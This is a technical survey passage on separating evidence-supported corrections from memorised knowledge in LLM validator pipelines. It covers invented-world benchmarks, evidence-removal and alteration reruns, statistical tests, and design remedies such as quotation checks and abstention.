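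A correct closed-book answer does not prove that a model ignored its evidence. In 220 of the cases that Abbas and colleagues examined, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages. It still reported the altered number in 191 of these cases (87%) when it saw the edited passages. The best of the ten detection methods they compared had the same problem because it measured how much the passages changed the model's probability of giving the number, which mostly reflected what the model already knew.

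A correction is not necessarily evidence-supported just because the validator follows altered evidence. When asked for Australia's capital, a validator may answer "Perth" if the passage names Perth but still answer "Canberra" without a passage, so an experimenter needs to test removing the evidence as well as altering it. If the question concerns something the validator cannot have learned, such as an invented place, it cannot recall the correct answer, and the two tests should agree.

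## Tests on facts the validator cannot have learned

If a validator corrects a draft about a country invented for the test, it cannot be relying on remembered facts about that country, so the correction must come from the evidence, the draft or luck. Experimenters can get such questions by inventing facts, waiting for new events, or checking that the facts are absent from a model's published training data. The questions should make memory useless but otherwise leave the task unchanged, and the second requirement is harder to meet.

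### Two versions of one world

In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) wrote two versions of the same encyclopaedia pages, one about real people and places and one about invented ones. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model rename everything with a proper name. Cities got invented city names, and related names changed together. For example, Vancouver became Metronis, so George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, became Altheon Metronis. They also shifted all dates by 39 years.

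A model then wrote each page from the renamed facts and put the real names back afterwards to make the second version. A model writing about Austria might add facts about Vienna from its training data, which contains nothing about an invented country. Finally, the researchers told a model that the names were disguised, asked it to guess the real subject of each page, and deleted the pages whose subjects it guessed correctly.

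This left over 6,000 pages in each version and 1,200 pairs of multi-hop questions. One question asks for the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born, and its twin asks the same about Derek Veylan. The knowledge advantage is the score on the real version minus the score on the invented one. The scores below measure how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100:

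| What the model receives | GPT-5-mini: real / invented | Advantage | Gemini 2.0 Flash: real / invented | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 21.6 / 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 / 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 / 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 / 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Results of repeated searches | 54.3 / 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 / 38.3 | 8.5 |
| All the necessary pages, among ten | 88.1 / 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 / 80.3 | −4.9 |

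The near-zero scores in the first row confirm that memory is useless in the invented world. A single search raised all the scores but did not reduce the real-world advantage. That advantage disappeared when the models received all the necessary pages, so it did not come from the models preferring their memory to the text they had found. Much of it came from the search itself. For GPT-5-mini, the top five results of a single search included 56% of the necessary pages in the real world and 45% in the invented one.

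Familiar facts helped more in a second task, where a model had to get from one page to another by following links. Even when it could read every page it visited, GPT-5-mini reached the target 52.3% of the time in the real world and 30.6% of the time in the invented one. Its written reasoning often mentioned things it had not yet read on any page, which it could use to guess where a link would lead.

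### The difference between two gains

These experiments tested models that answer questions, but the same paired texts could test a validator. The experimenter would measure the validation gain on both versions and subtract one from the other. If *a* is the reasoner's accuracy, *F* the final accuracy, and the subscripts R and I stand for the real and invented versions, then

(*F*<sub>R</sub> − *a*<sub>R</sub>) − (*F*<sub>I</sub> − *a*<sub>I</sub>) = (*F*<sub>R</sub> − *F*<sub>I</sub>) − (*a*<sub>R</sub> − *a*<sub>I</sub>)

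The right-hand side is the whole system's knowledge advantage minus the reasoner's alone. The difference between the gains therefore estimates how much the validator's knowledge adds to the reasoner's own.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Both models receive the relevant passages, and there are 1,000 questions in each version:

| | Real version | Invented version |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner's accuracy | 60% | 50% |
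| Wrong drafts repaired | 220 of 400 (55%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Right drafts harmed | 20 of 600 (3.3%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 62% |
| Measured gain | 20 points | 12 points |

By the simple estimate, the validator's knowledge accounts for 8 of the 20 points. This is probably too low, because the reasoner makes more mistakes in the invented version and so leaves more to repair. At the repair and harm rates from the invented version, the validator would have gained only 8.4 points on the real drafts (0.4 × 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.084), so knowledge would account for 11.6 points.

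An experimenter could avoid this adjustment by using the same drafts in both versions. The reasoner would write them in the invented version, and a program would replace the invented names with the real ones for the other version. Draft accuracy would then be equal, so any difference in the gains would come from the validator.

The gain that remains in the invented version is good evidence that the validator used the passages, since it had almost no other source for the facts. But the validator could have ignored the draft and answered the question from the passages, so the comparison with a placeholder draft is still needed to show that it checked the draft.

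No study appears to have run this comparison on a validator.

### Whether the two versions are equally hard

The estimate assumes that the versions differ only in how useful memory is. The reading results above cast doubt on this. When four models received all the necessary pages, each scored higher in the invented world, by 2.0 to 10.3 points. Gu and colleagues suggest that memories of the real facts distracted the models. Scoring may also have contributed, because it gives credit only for the expected name, and a real place often has several names while an invented place has only the one on the page.

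In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction. They replaced the names, dates and other numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, then gave nine models the original and altered texts and asked questions about them. All nine did better on the original texts, by 1.3 to 5.3 points overall. On questions that required inference and whose answers changed with the names, the difference was 7 to 16 points.

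The two studies built their real versions differently, which may explain the disagreement. MemoReason uses actual Wikipedia text, which the models had probably seen in training, while SynthWorlds uses new text even for the pages that state real facts. MemoReason also changes quantities such as populations, whereas the SynthWorlds pages leave them out.

Tighidet and colleagues argue that the models were not simply recalling stored answers. When a model answered a reasoning question about an invented text incorrectly, it gave the answer from the real text only 1.0–3.2% of the time. This is weak evidence, because once every name has changed, little in the prompt would cue the real answer, even if the model relies on that answer when the names are real.

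They also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Accidentally leaving some real names in place can therefore make the invented version harder, because the text contradicts what the model has learned about them.

Differences this large could make the estimate unreliable, since many validation gains are no larger. One safeguard is to repeat the comparison with the same model as reasoner and validator. That validator knows no more than the reasoner, so if the gains still differ greatly after adjusting for draft accuracy, that would suggest the versions are not equally hard.

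Hiding names instead of replacing them creates a bigger problem. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) masked the names in 2,554 real claims, mostly from around 2020, with labels such as "PERSON 1". When Qwen3-14B judged the claims without evidence, masking reduced the share of true claims it accepted from 42.1% to 13.1%. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because it now called almost everything false, which was correct for 68% of the claims.

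Lu and Setiawan attribute most of the fall to the model losing access to memorised facts. As a control they used GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all the claims. Hiding the names made it accept more true claims, 68.6% instead of 39.4%. But GPT-2-XL is a far weaker model, so its result is weak evidence of how a capable model reacts to missing information. One masked claim was that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person, because the software had mistaken COVID-19 for a person. Nobody could judge that claim, even if they remembered 2020. Invented names at least leave a claim that can be checked against the supplied evidence.

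### When memory writes the search query

A validator that searches for its own evidence can use what it already knows to write the query, before it reads any results. If the draft answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Sydney", a validator that knows the right answer can search for "Canberra capital of Australia" and find a useful page more easily than one that has only the question and the wrong draft.

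Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, studied two search methods that can let a model's own knowledge leak into fact-checking. A model first writes a hypothetical passage that might settle the claim, and the system then searches for real documents that resemble it. Errors in the passage should not matter much. Across seven models and three fact-checking datasets, however, 28–84% of the passages contained a sentence that followed from the gold evidence.

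The table shows the results on FEVER when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages for one of these methods, HyDE:

| Search query and claims | Gold evidence found in top five results | Verdict score (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone, all claims | 26.8% | 53.1 |
| With written passage, all claims | 37.3% | 55.6 |
| Passage already contained evidence (83.5% of claims) | 40.0% | 57.8 |
| Passage did not contain evidence | 23.4% | 41.9 |

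Yoon and colleagues conclude that the method helps consistently only when the model has already written down the evidence, though they do not claim to have shown that memory is the cause. However, the first row of the comparison covers all claims, and those for which GPT-4o-mini could not produce the evidence are probably more obscure and harder to search for by any method. The written passages may have helped with those claims too.

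The 83.5% may also overstate what the model remembered. If a claim is true, a passage that only rewords it also follows from the evidence, and the researchers filtered out only near-exact copies. The results still raise serious doubt about whether retrieval protects against leakage, and the lower search success in the invented SynthWorlds pages adds to that doubt.

Experiments that remove evidence can miss the effect of what a validator learned in training. Suppose a validator corrects a draft when it finds the encyclopaedia page on Canberra, but not when that page is removed. The correction depends on the page, but the validator may have found it only because its search used facts it learned in training. On unfamiliar facts, both the search and the correction could fail. Experimenters can keep this knowledge from affecting the search by giving the validator the same passages in every condition,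 or by using only the question as the search query.

### Searching the training data

Experimenters can also use real questions to separate memory from evidence if they know what the model was trained on. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used nanochat, a family of small models trained mainly on a public set of 97 million educational web pages. They searched these pages for the answer to each question in two standard collections and had another model discard coincidental matches. They found answers to 66% of the questions in Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and 71% of those in SQuAD, which are based on Wikipedia passages.

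Without a passage to read, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 19.6% of the Natural Questions items whose answers were in the training text, and 0.8% of the others. Sorting the items this way therefore worked well, but the model still could not give most of the answers in the training text from memory. The larger models were more than twice as accurate on answers that appeared on more than fifty pages as on those that appeared on one to five.

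The models also did better on questions covered by their training text than on other questions when they were given the SQuAD passage. For models with 1.9 to 2.2 billion parameters, the advantage was 4–6 points when another model judged the answers and 10–13 points when only exact matches counted. Gu, Jedidi and Lin take this as a sign that memory complements evidence. But the two groups contain different questions, and topics that appear on many educational pages may also have clearer passages or simpler answers.

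A validator study that compared gains on the two sets would have the same weakness. Paired invented questions avoid it. One solution would be to train the same small model twice, once with the relevant pages and once without, and compare the two versions as validators on identical drafts.

### Events after the training data ends

Recent events are the most natural source of unfamiliar facts, and PAVE's post-cutoff claims are one example. But a developer's stated training cutoff is not a reliable guide to where a model's knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates this boundary by finding when a model's answers about dated events get worse. It places the boundary at January 2024 for the small Gemma 3-4B, whose average score fell from 0.36 to 0.14 out of 2. Because the model scored low even on earlier events, its boundary is hard to see.

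Asking a model directly often shows that it knows facts its training cutoff suggests it should not. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that a model already knew about 12 of the 20 events considered for a post-cutoff test. *Retrieved but Not Read* used only facts that changed after 16 February 2026 and excluded changes announced before that month, but GPT-5.6 Luna still answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without searching. Closed-book scores on new events in *FutureBench* (2026) were lower, at 1.3–10.0%. Experimenters should therefore measure the closed-book baseline even on recent facts instead of assuming it is zero.

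Unfamiliar facts can also change how a validator behaves. In the closest existing test, *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), models had to decide whether bibliographic references were genuine. Without looking anything up, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine references to papers mostly from 2021–2023, and 75.9% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025. Most of the other models also wrongly flagged a much larger share of the references to recent papers. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had some of the most recent training data, hardly changed.

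Kim and colleagues cannot tell whether the two Claude models remembered the recent papers or were better at recognising the limits of their knowledge. The experiment also measured verdicts, not the gain to a reasoner. But it suggests that a validator may reject correct drafts because their subject is unfamiliar. If that happened with invented names, the difference between the gains would include the effect of these wrong rejections as well as the loss of useful knowledge.

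Asking a model to be careful may not solve this. *FutureBench* tested models on passages about new events, some with false answers, and tried a prompt that asked for verification. With this prompt, Claude 3.7 stopped repeating the false answer in 247 cases, but because it lacked the relevant knowledge, it gave the right answer in only four of them and abstained in the rest. The prompt also lowered its accuracy on true passages from 71.6% to 56.0%.

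Older benchmarks also include some evidence that did not exist when people made the claims. Lu and Setiawan dated the evidence for 2,513 of the fact-checked claims in AVeriTeC. Qwen3-14B judged 75.3% of them correctly without evidence, 78.2% with only the evidence they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% with all of it. They found no earlier evidence for over half of the claims, so much of the increase from 78.2% to 84.4% comes from having any evidence at all. For the rest, later evidence added 3.1 points, which they treat as an upper limit on the benefit of hindsight.

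A validator tested on such claims may remember whether they turned out to be true, and its evidence may include reports published later. It would have neither advantage with a new rumour. Lu and Setiawan say that nobody has yet built a dataset that pairs claims made after a model's training with dated evidence. PAVE comes close, but its recent claims are all true.

### What each method costs

Invented worlds are now cheap to make. The SynthWorlds pages and questions cost $372 in model fees, about half of which paid for checking whether a model could guess the real subjects. Experimenters can also generate a new world whenever an old one ends up in training data. But ensuring quality takes more human work. People spent about 200 hours on MemoReason's 100 documents and had to correct almost half of the questions and answers that a model had drafted.

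Disguised facts can still reveal the originals in ways that are easy to miss. SynthWorlds removed pages that mentioned einsteinium, for example, because the element's name gives away the scientist it was named after. Invented facts can also seem unnatural, and an unfamiliar country might make the validator more likely to reject a correct draft.

Recent events avoid these problems, but a newer model may already have learned about them. A developer who switches to a newer validator may therefore have to collect new questions, and cannot compare the two validators fairly on the old ones. Open training data gives the clearest record of what a model could have learned, but only for models trained on that data. The largest nanochat model has 2.2 billion parameters, far fewer than the strong models developers usually choose as validators, and the makers of most leading models do not publish their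 training data. For those validators, invented facts are the most practical option, as long as the experimenter first tests whether the two versions are equally hard.

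## How to tell evidence-supported corrections from remembered ones

Tests on invented facts can show whether a validator is able to work from evidence, but developers usually want to know how many of an existing pipeline's corrections on real questions depend on the evidence. The procedure below combines the earlier controls, each of which rules out one explanation, and runs them on the same drafts. It isn't an established standard, and no published study appears to have run all of it on one pipeline.

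### Four reruns of the validator

The developer first saves the reasoner's drafts, so that every run starts from the same ones, then runs the validator normally and records each repair and harm. Four reruns follow, each with one difference from the normal run:

1. Nothing changes. This measures how often answers change by chance.
2. The validator gets no evidence.
3. The validator gets evidence altered to support a different but plausible answer.
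4. The validator gets the true evidence and an empty placeholder instead of the draft, as in the four-condition split.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* shows why the first rerun matters. The researchers copied four words of a model's answer into a passage and counted how often the model then cited the passage. One version of the experiment used only passages the model had already cited for another sentence, so the citation rate without the copied words was 100%. Without that baseline, the 79–90% rate with the copied words would look like strong evidence that they attracted the citation.

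If the reasoner also read the evidence, its draft may quote the passages. Removing the passages from the validator's prompt then leaves part of the evidence in the draft, and altering them leaves the original answer there. The developer should edit the quotations too, or count such drafts separately. The rest of the prompt has to stay the same, because other changes can affect how often a model answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues found that a model did so in 5.4% of cases when the prompt contained no worked examples and in 12.6% when it contained four.

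The second and third reruns together give four main outcomes for a repair:

| Without evidence | With altered evidence | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The repair disappears | The validator gives the altered answer | The evidence supplied the answer |
| The repair disappears | The validator still gives the true answer | The evidence may have reminded the validator of something it knew |
| The repair remains | The validator gives the altered answer | The validator can use the evidence, but did not need it |
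| The repair remains | The validator still gives the true answer | Nothing shows that the repair depended on the evidence |

A case is undetermined when the validator gives both the true and the altered value, or neither. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, 19–24% of records contained neither.

The second outcome is possible because related text can help a model recall a fact. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a question and an incomplete set of retrieved facts, then write down the missing ones. According to an LLM-based evaluation, over 80% of the added facts did not follow from the retrieved ones, and more than half were facts that direct questions had failed to elicit. The training probably made such recall more common than it would be in an ordinary validator.

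The last outcome doesn't prove that the validator remembered the answer. It may have worked the answer out, detected a contradiction in the draft, or judged the altered passage to be wrong. The fourth rerun helps test whether the repair depended on the draft. If the repair disappears when the placeholder replaces the draft, it probably did.

### A worked example

Suppose the reasoner gets 100 of 200 questions right. The validator corrects 50 of the wrong answers and makes 10 of the right ones wrong, so the system gets 140 right and the measured gain is 20 percentage points.

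Without the evidence, the validator still makes 38 of the 50 corrections. When the developer alters the evidence, the validator gives the altered answer on 8 of those 38 questions and keeps the true answer on the other 30.

| Result | Repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Needed the evidence | 12 | 24% |
| Followed the evidence, although the validator could do without it | 8 | 16% |
| Showed no dependence on the evidence | 30 | 60% |

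The evidence-supported share is 24% under a strict definition, which counts only repairs that would not occur without the evidence. It is 40% under a broad definition, which also counts the 8 repairs where the validator would follow a passage that contradicts what it knows. The strict share is the one to use when deciding whether retrieval is worth adding. The broad share is more relevant when the facts may change, since what the validator knows may then be out of date.

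Neither share is enough to tell whether the validator checked the drafts. If 9 of the 12 repairs that needed the evidence remain when the placeholder replaces the draft, the validator could answer those 9 questions directly from the passages. Only 3 of the 50 repairs then needed both the evidence and the draft, although a paper might attribute the whole gain to checking drafts against evidence.

### When evidence and memory would both suffice

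A correction is overdetermined if either of two sources would have been enough to produce it. Suppose a validator learned in training that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the passage it is given also contains this fact. It would still correct "Sydney" if either the passage or the memory were removed. Each source therefore looks unnecessary when tested separately, though at least one must have contributed.

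All 38 repairs that still occur without the evidence could be of this kind, if the true passages contain the answers. The 8 differ from the 30 only in what happens when the sources disagree. This difference doesn't show which source the validator used when they agreed, so the broad share is not the fraction of repairs that the evidence caused.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to settle such cases by training small classifiers on the internal states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each training example offered only one source for the answer. Either the passage contained a name that the model could not recall, or the researchers had removed from the passage a name that the model could recall. The better classifiers told the two kinds of example apart with a macro-F1 above 0.9. When either source alone was sufficient,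 the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage.

This is close to what Abbas and colleagues found in their experiment, where Qwen2.5-7B followed an edited passage in 87% of cases despite knowing the original number. The tasks differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but both results suggest that models often use a passage even when they know the answer.

The classifier still doesn't solve the attribution problem. It has to choose one of two labels, so it can't show that both sources contributed. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) also warns that an internal pattern can predict which source a model follows without influencing the choice. Fouilhé and colleagues describe earlier work in which model components that seemed to specialise in context or memory swapped roles when the conflict changed slightly. Each model needs its own classifier, and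 the makers of most commercial models don't give outsiders access to internal states.

Methods that compare the probabilities of a model's words with and without the passages don't need internal states, but they are less accurate. The best one Abbas and colleagues tested had an average ROC-AUC of 0.79 when they specified which number was in dispute. When it had to check every number in the answer, its score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668. Even at the most favourable setting, more than half of the answers it flagged as coming from memory were false positives.

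A single correction can also contain several claims with different sources. *CiteEval* (2025) gives the example of a sentence claiming that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can direct traffic. The cited source supports only the first claim. A developer should split such corrections into separate claims and test each one.

### Harms and unchanged answers

Harms, where the validator makes a correct draft wrong, need the same reruns as repairs. A harm should disappear without the evidence if the validator misread a passage, but remain if the validator remembered something false. A developer who traces only the repairs will measure the evidence's benefits but miss the errors it causes.

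Removing the evidence can also change the result on questions where the validator originally neither repaired nor harmed the draft, so the developer should rerun all 200 questions. Suppose the results in the example are as follows:

| Effect of removing the evidence | Questions |
|---|---|
| A repair disappears | 12 |
| The validator harms a right draft that it had left right | 5 |
| A harm disappears | 3 |
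| The validator repairs a wrong draft that it had left wrong | 6 |

The system gets 17 questions right only with the evidence and 9 right only without it. The evidence therefore adds a net 8 correct answers, or 4 of the 20 points, and the system would still score 66% without it.

### Repeated runs and statistical tests

A repair can disappear by chance. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the model Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It gave the same verdict on only 11 of them, even though it rejected similar numbers each time (9, then 8). In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a small model judge 300 claims five times, with the evidence passages in a different order each time. All five verdicts agreed on only 200 claims.

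The unchanged rerun allows a rough correction for chance. Some repairs will probably disappear even in that rerun, because the original 50 include lucky successes. If 5 disappear, chance could explain about 5 of the 12 that disappear without the evidence. That leaves 7, or 14% of the original repairs.

Running each condition several times is better, but it won't reliably label every repair. If a repair occurs in four of five runs with the evidence and one of five without it, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 21% of the time. The shares across all repairs are more reliable than the individual labels.

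Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that random variation in models' answers usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 8 points for a single paired comparison to be significant. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this to 2–4 points. But repeated runs cannot make up for a small or unrepresentative set of questions, and several runs of one question don't count as several questions.

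Every condition uses the same questions, so the comparison should be paired. McNemar's test, which Ning and colleagues used, considers only the questions on which two conditions give different results. If *b* questions are right only in the first condition and *c* only in the second, the statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. The overall gain in the example has *b* = 50 repairs and *c* = 10 harms, which gives 25.4. A result that extreme would arise by chance less than once in a million times. For the contribution of the evidence, *b* = 17 and *c* = 9, which gives 1.9 and a probability of about 17%. The developer can be confident that the second model raised the score, but not that the evidence did.

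*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses an exact version of the test when fewer than 25 questions differ between the conditions. A developer who makes several comparisons should also set a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction, which *C2-Faith* (2026) applies to comparisons between judges, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with three tests, each probability would have to be below 1.7%.

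The shares should also be reported with intervals. With 50 repairs, the 95% interval is about 14–37% for the strict share and 28–54% for the broad one. Narrowing the strict interval to about ±5 percentage points would take about 280 repairs, or about 1,100 questions at the same repair rate. The real uncertainty is greater because these intervals don't account for repairs that disappear by chance.

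### What a report should include

Pavlíček and colleagues published one of the closest examples of such an audit, although they studied fact-checking instead of draft correction. Their first model judged each claim from a fixed set of passages. In a second stage, two models quoted passages for or against the claim, and a third, the auditor, judged what the quotations established. A program then replaced the first verdict if the quotations passed its rules.

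With a 9-billion-parameter model in every role, the second stage raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 195. It corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 7 correct ones wrong. Asking the first model five times and taking a majority vote gave 196 correct verdicts with similar compute, so the extra roles were no more accurate than repetition.

Another of their results shows why each model's own score matters. A 27-billion-parameter model got 156 verdicts right alone and 186 after a second stage with the smaller model as auditor. This 10-point gain only matched the smaller model's score alone, which was also 186. The larger model was the weaker judge on this test, so developers should measure which model is stronger instead of relying on size.

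A report on a validation pipeline should therefore include:

- the accuracy of the reasoner and of the stronger model, each working alone with the same evidence and a computing budget equal to the pipeline's;
- the result when the reasoner's own model is the validator;
- repairs and harms as separate counts, for the normal run and every rerun;
- the number of runs per condition, and how many answers changed when nothing else did;
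- the way the experimenters altered the evidence, and the share of undetermined cases.

Kwon and colleagues ran controls of this kind on their system for multi-hop questions. They had the reasoner check its own steps, and they trained a second validator on examples from a weaker teacher model. The second validator kept about two thirds of the gain in a small test, so a powerful teacher does not explain most of the improvement. They also removed one necessary passage from the prompt. Accuracy averaged 44.9%, and it rose to 85.8% when the system used the validator's queries to search for more text. These tests show that the evidence matters to the system as a whole. Removing the passages from the validator but not from the reasoner would show how much the validator itself depends on them.

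### Design remedies and how they fail

Developers can also try to design the pipeline to prevent leakage. The simplest way is to have the validator return only a verdict, although repeated rejections can still lead the reasoner to the validator's own answer.

A looser limit lets the validator explain an error but not suggest a fix. Kwon and colleagues found that this kept a little under 60% of the full gain across three reasoners. The remaining gain may have come from useful guidance or from the validator disclosing answers. Feedback with no task knowledge provides a baseline for this comparison. *ReCrit* (2026) uses stock messages that challenge the answer, neutrally ask for a check, or endorse the answer.

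Another remedy is to require a quotation for every verdict. In *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), the system changes a verdict to "unknown" if the validator cites no valid evidence. A program can easily check whether a quotation appears in the source, and this check catches some answers from memory. *GRACE* (2026) reports that two small models answering questions about Canadian law produced many more untraceable quotations when they couldn't see the statute.

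But a genuine quotation can be irrelevant. Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the evidence for each claim with passages written for other claims. The system then refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals by quoting an unrelated passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation passed the program's check because it was real. A validator can also take the answer from its own knowledge and then look for a sentence that agrees with it.

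Hiding names makes it harder for a validator to recognise a question, but it can also spoil the question. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), a model correctly named the European country with the most Nobel laureates in science, but answered with a made-up placeholder when a label replaced "Europe". In a medical question, anonymisation removed all but one answer option, and the model's answer changed from wrong to right.

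A validator can also often work out a hidden name from the other details in the passage. *RAT-Bench* (2026) tests whether a reader can identify people from the details left in anonymised text, and cites earlier research in which postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to identify 87% of Americans.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) goes further and hides names during training. This cut the closed-book score from 34.1 to 2.9 and raised the score on factual questions from 43.1 to 48.1. A simple classifier could still identify the entity from the model's internal states 52.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% for an ordinary model. The method requires training a model from scratch, so developers cannot apply it to an existing one.

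A validator that is allowed to abstain doesn't have to guess or answer from memory, but its instructions need to define when to abstain. *LLMpedia* (2026) instructs its fact-checker to treat evidence that doesn't mention a claim as "insufficient", never as a refutation. Even so, models may not abstain at the right times. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites research in which large models answered when the context was insufficient, while small models abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient.

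By contrast, Pavlíček and colleagues found that their smaller model gave a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims when it had only unrelated passages, compared with 21 for the larger one. Most of these verdicts were correct, so accuracy alone would not show that the models were answering without evidence. But the larger model also abstained more often when it had the real evidence, on 151 claims compared with 93 for the smaller one. It seems to have been more reluctant to give verdicts in general, and no better at recognising when evidence was missing. Researchers who use evidence-removal tests such as Fact-Ablated Evaluation, or training methods such as REAL, should therefore also report how often the validator abstains when the evidence is sufficient.

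Some abstentions come from the program's rules rather than the validator. One claim in the same study was that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the passages gave figures of 8.2%, 10% and 10.9%. The models quoted these figures, and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. The program still blocked the verdict because its rules allowed numbers to be compared only if the claim stated the period. Developers should count such cases separately from the validator's own abstentions, since loosening the rule, rather than retraining the validator, would fix them.
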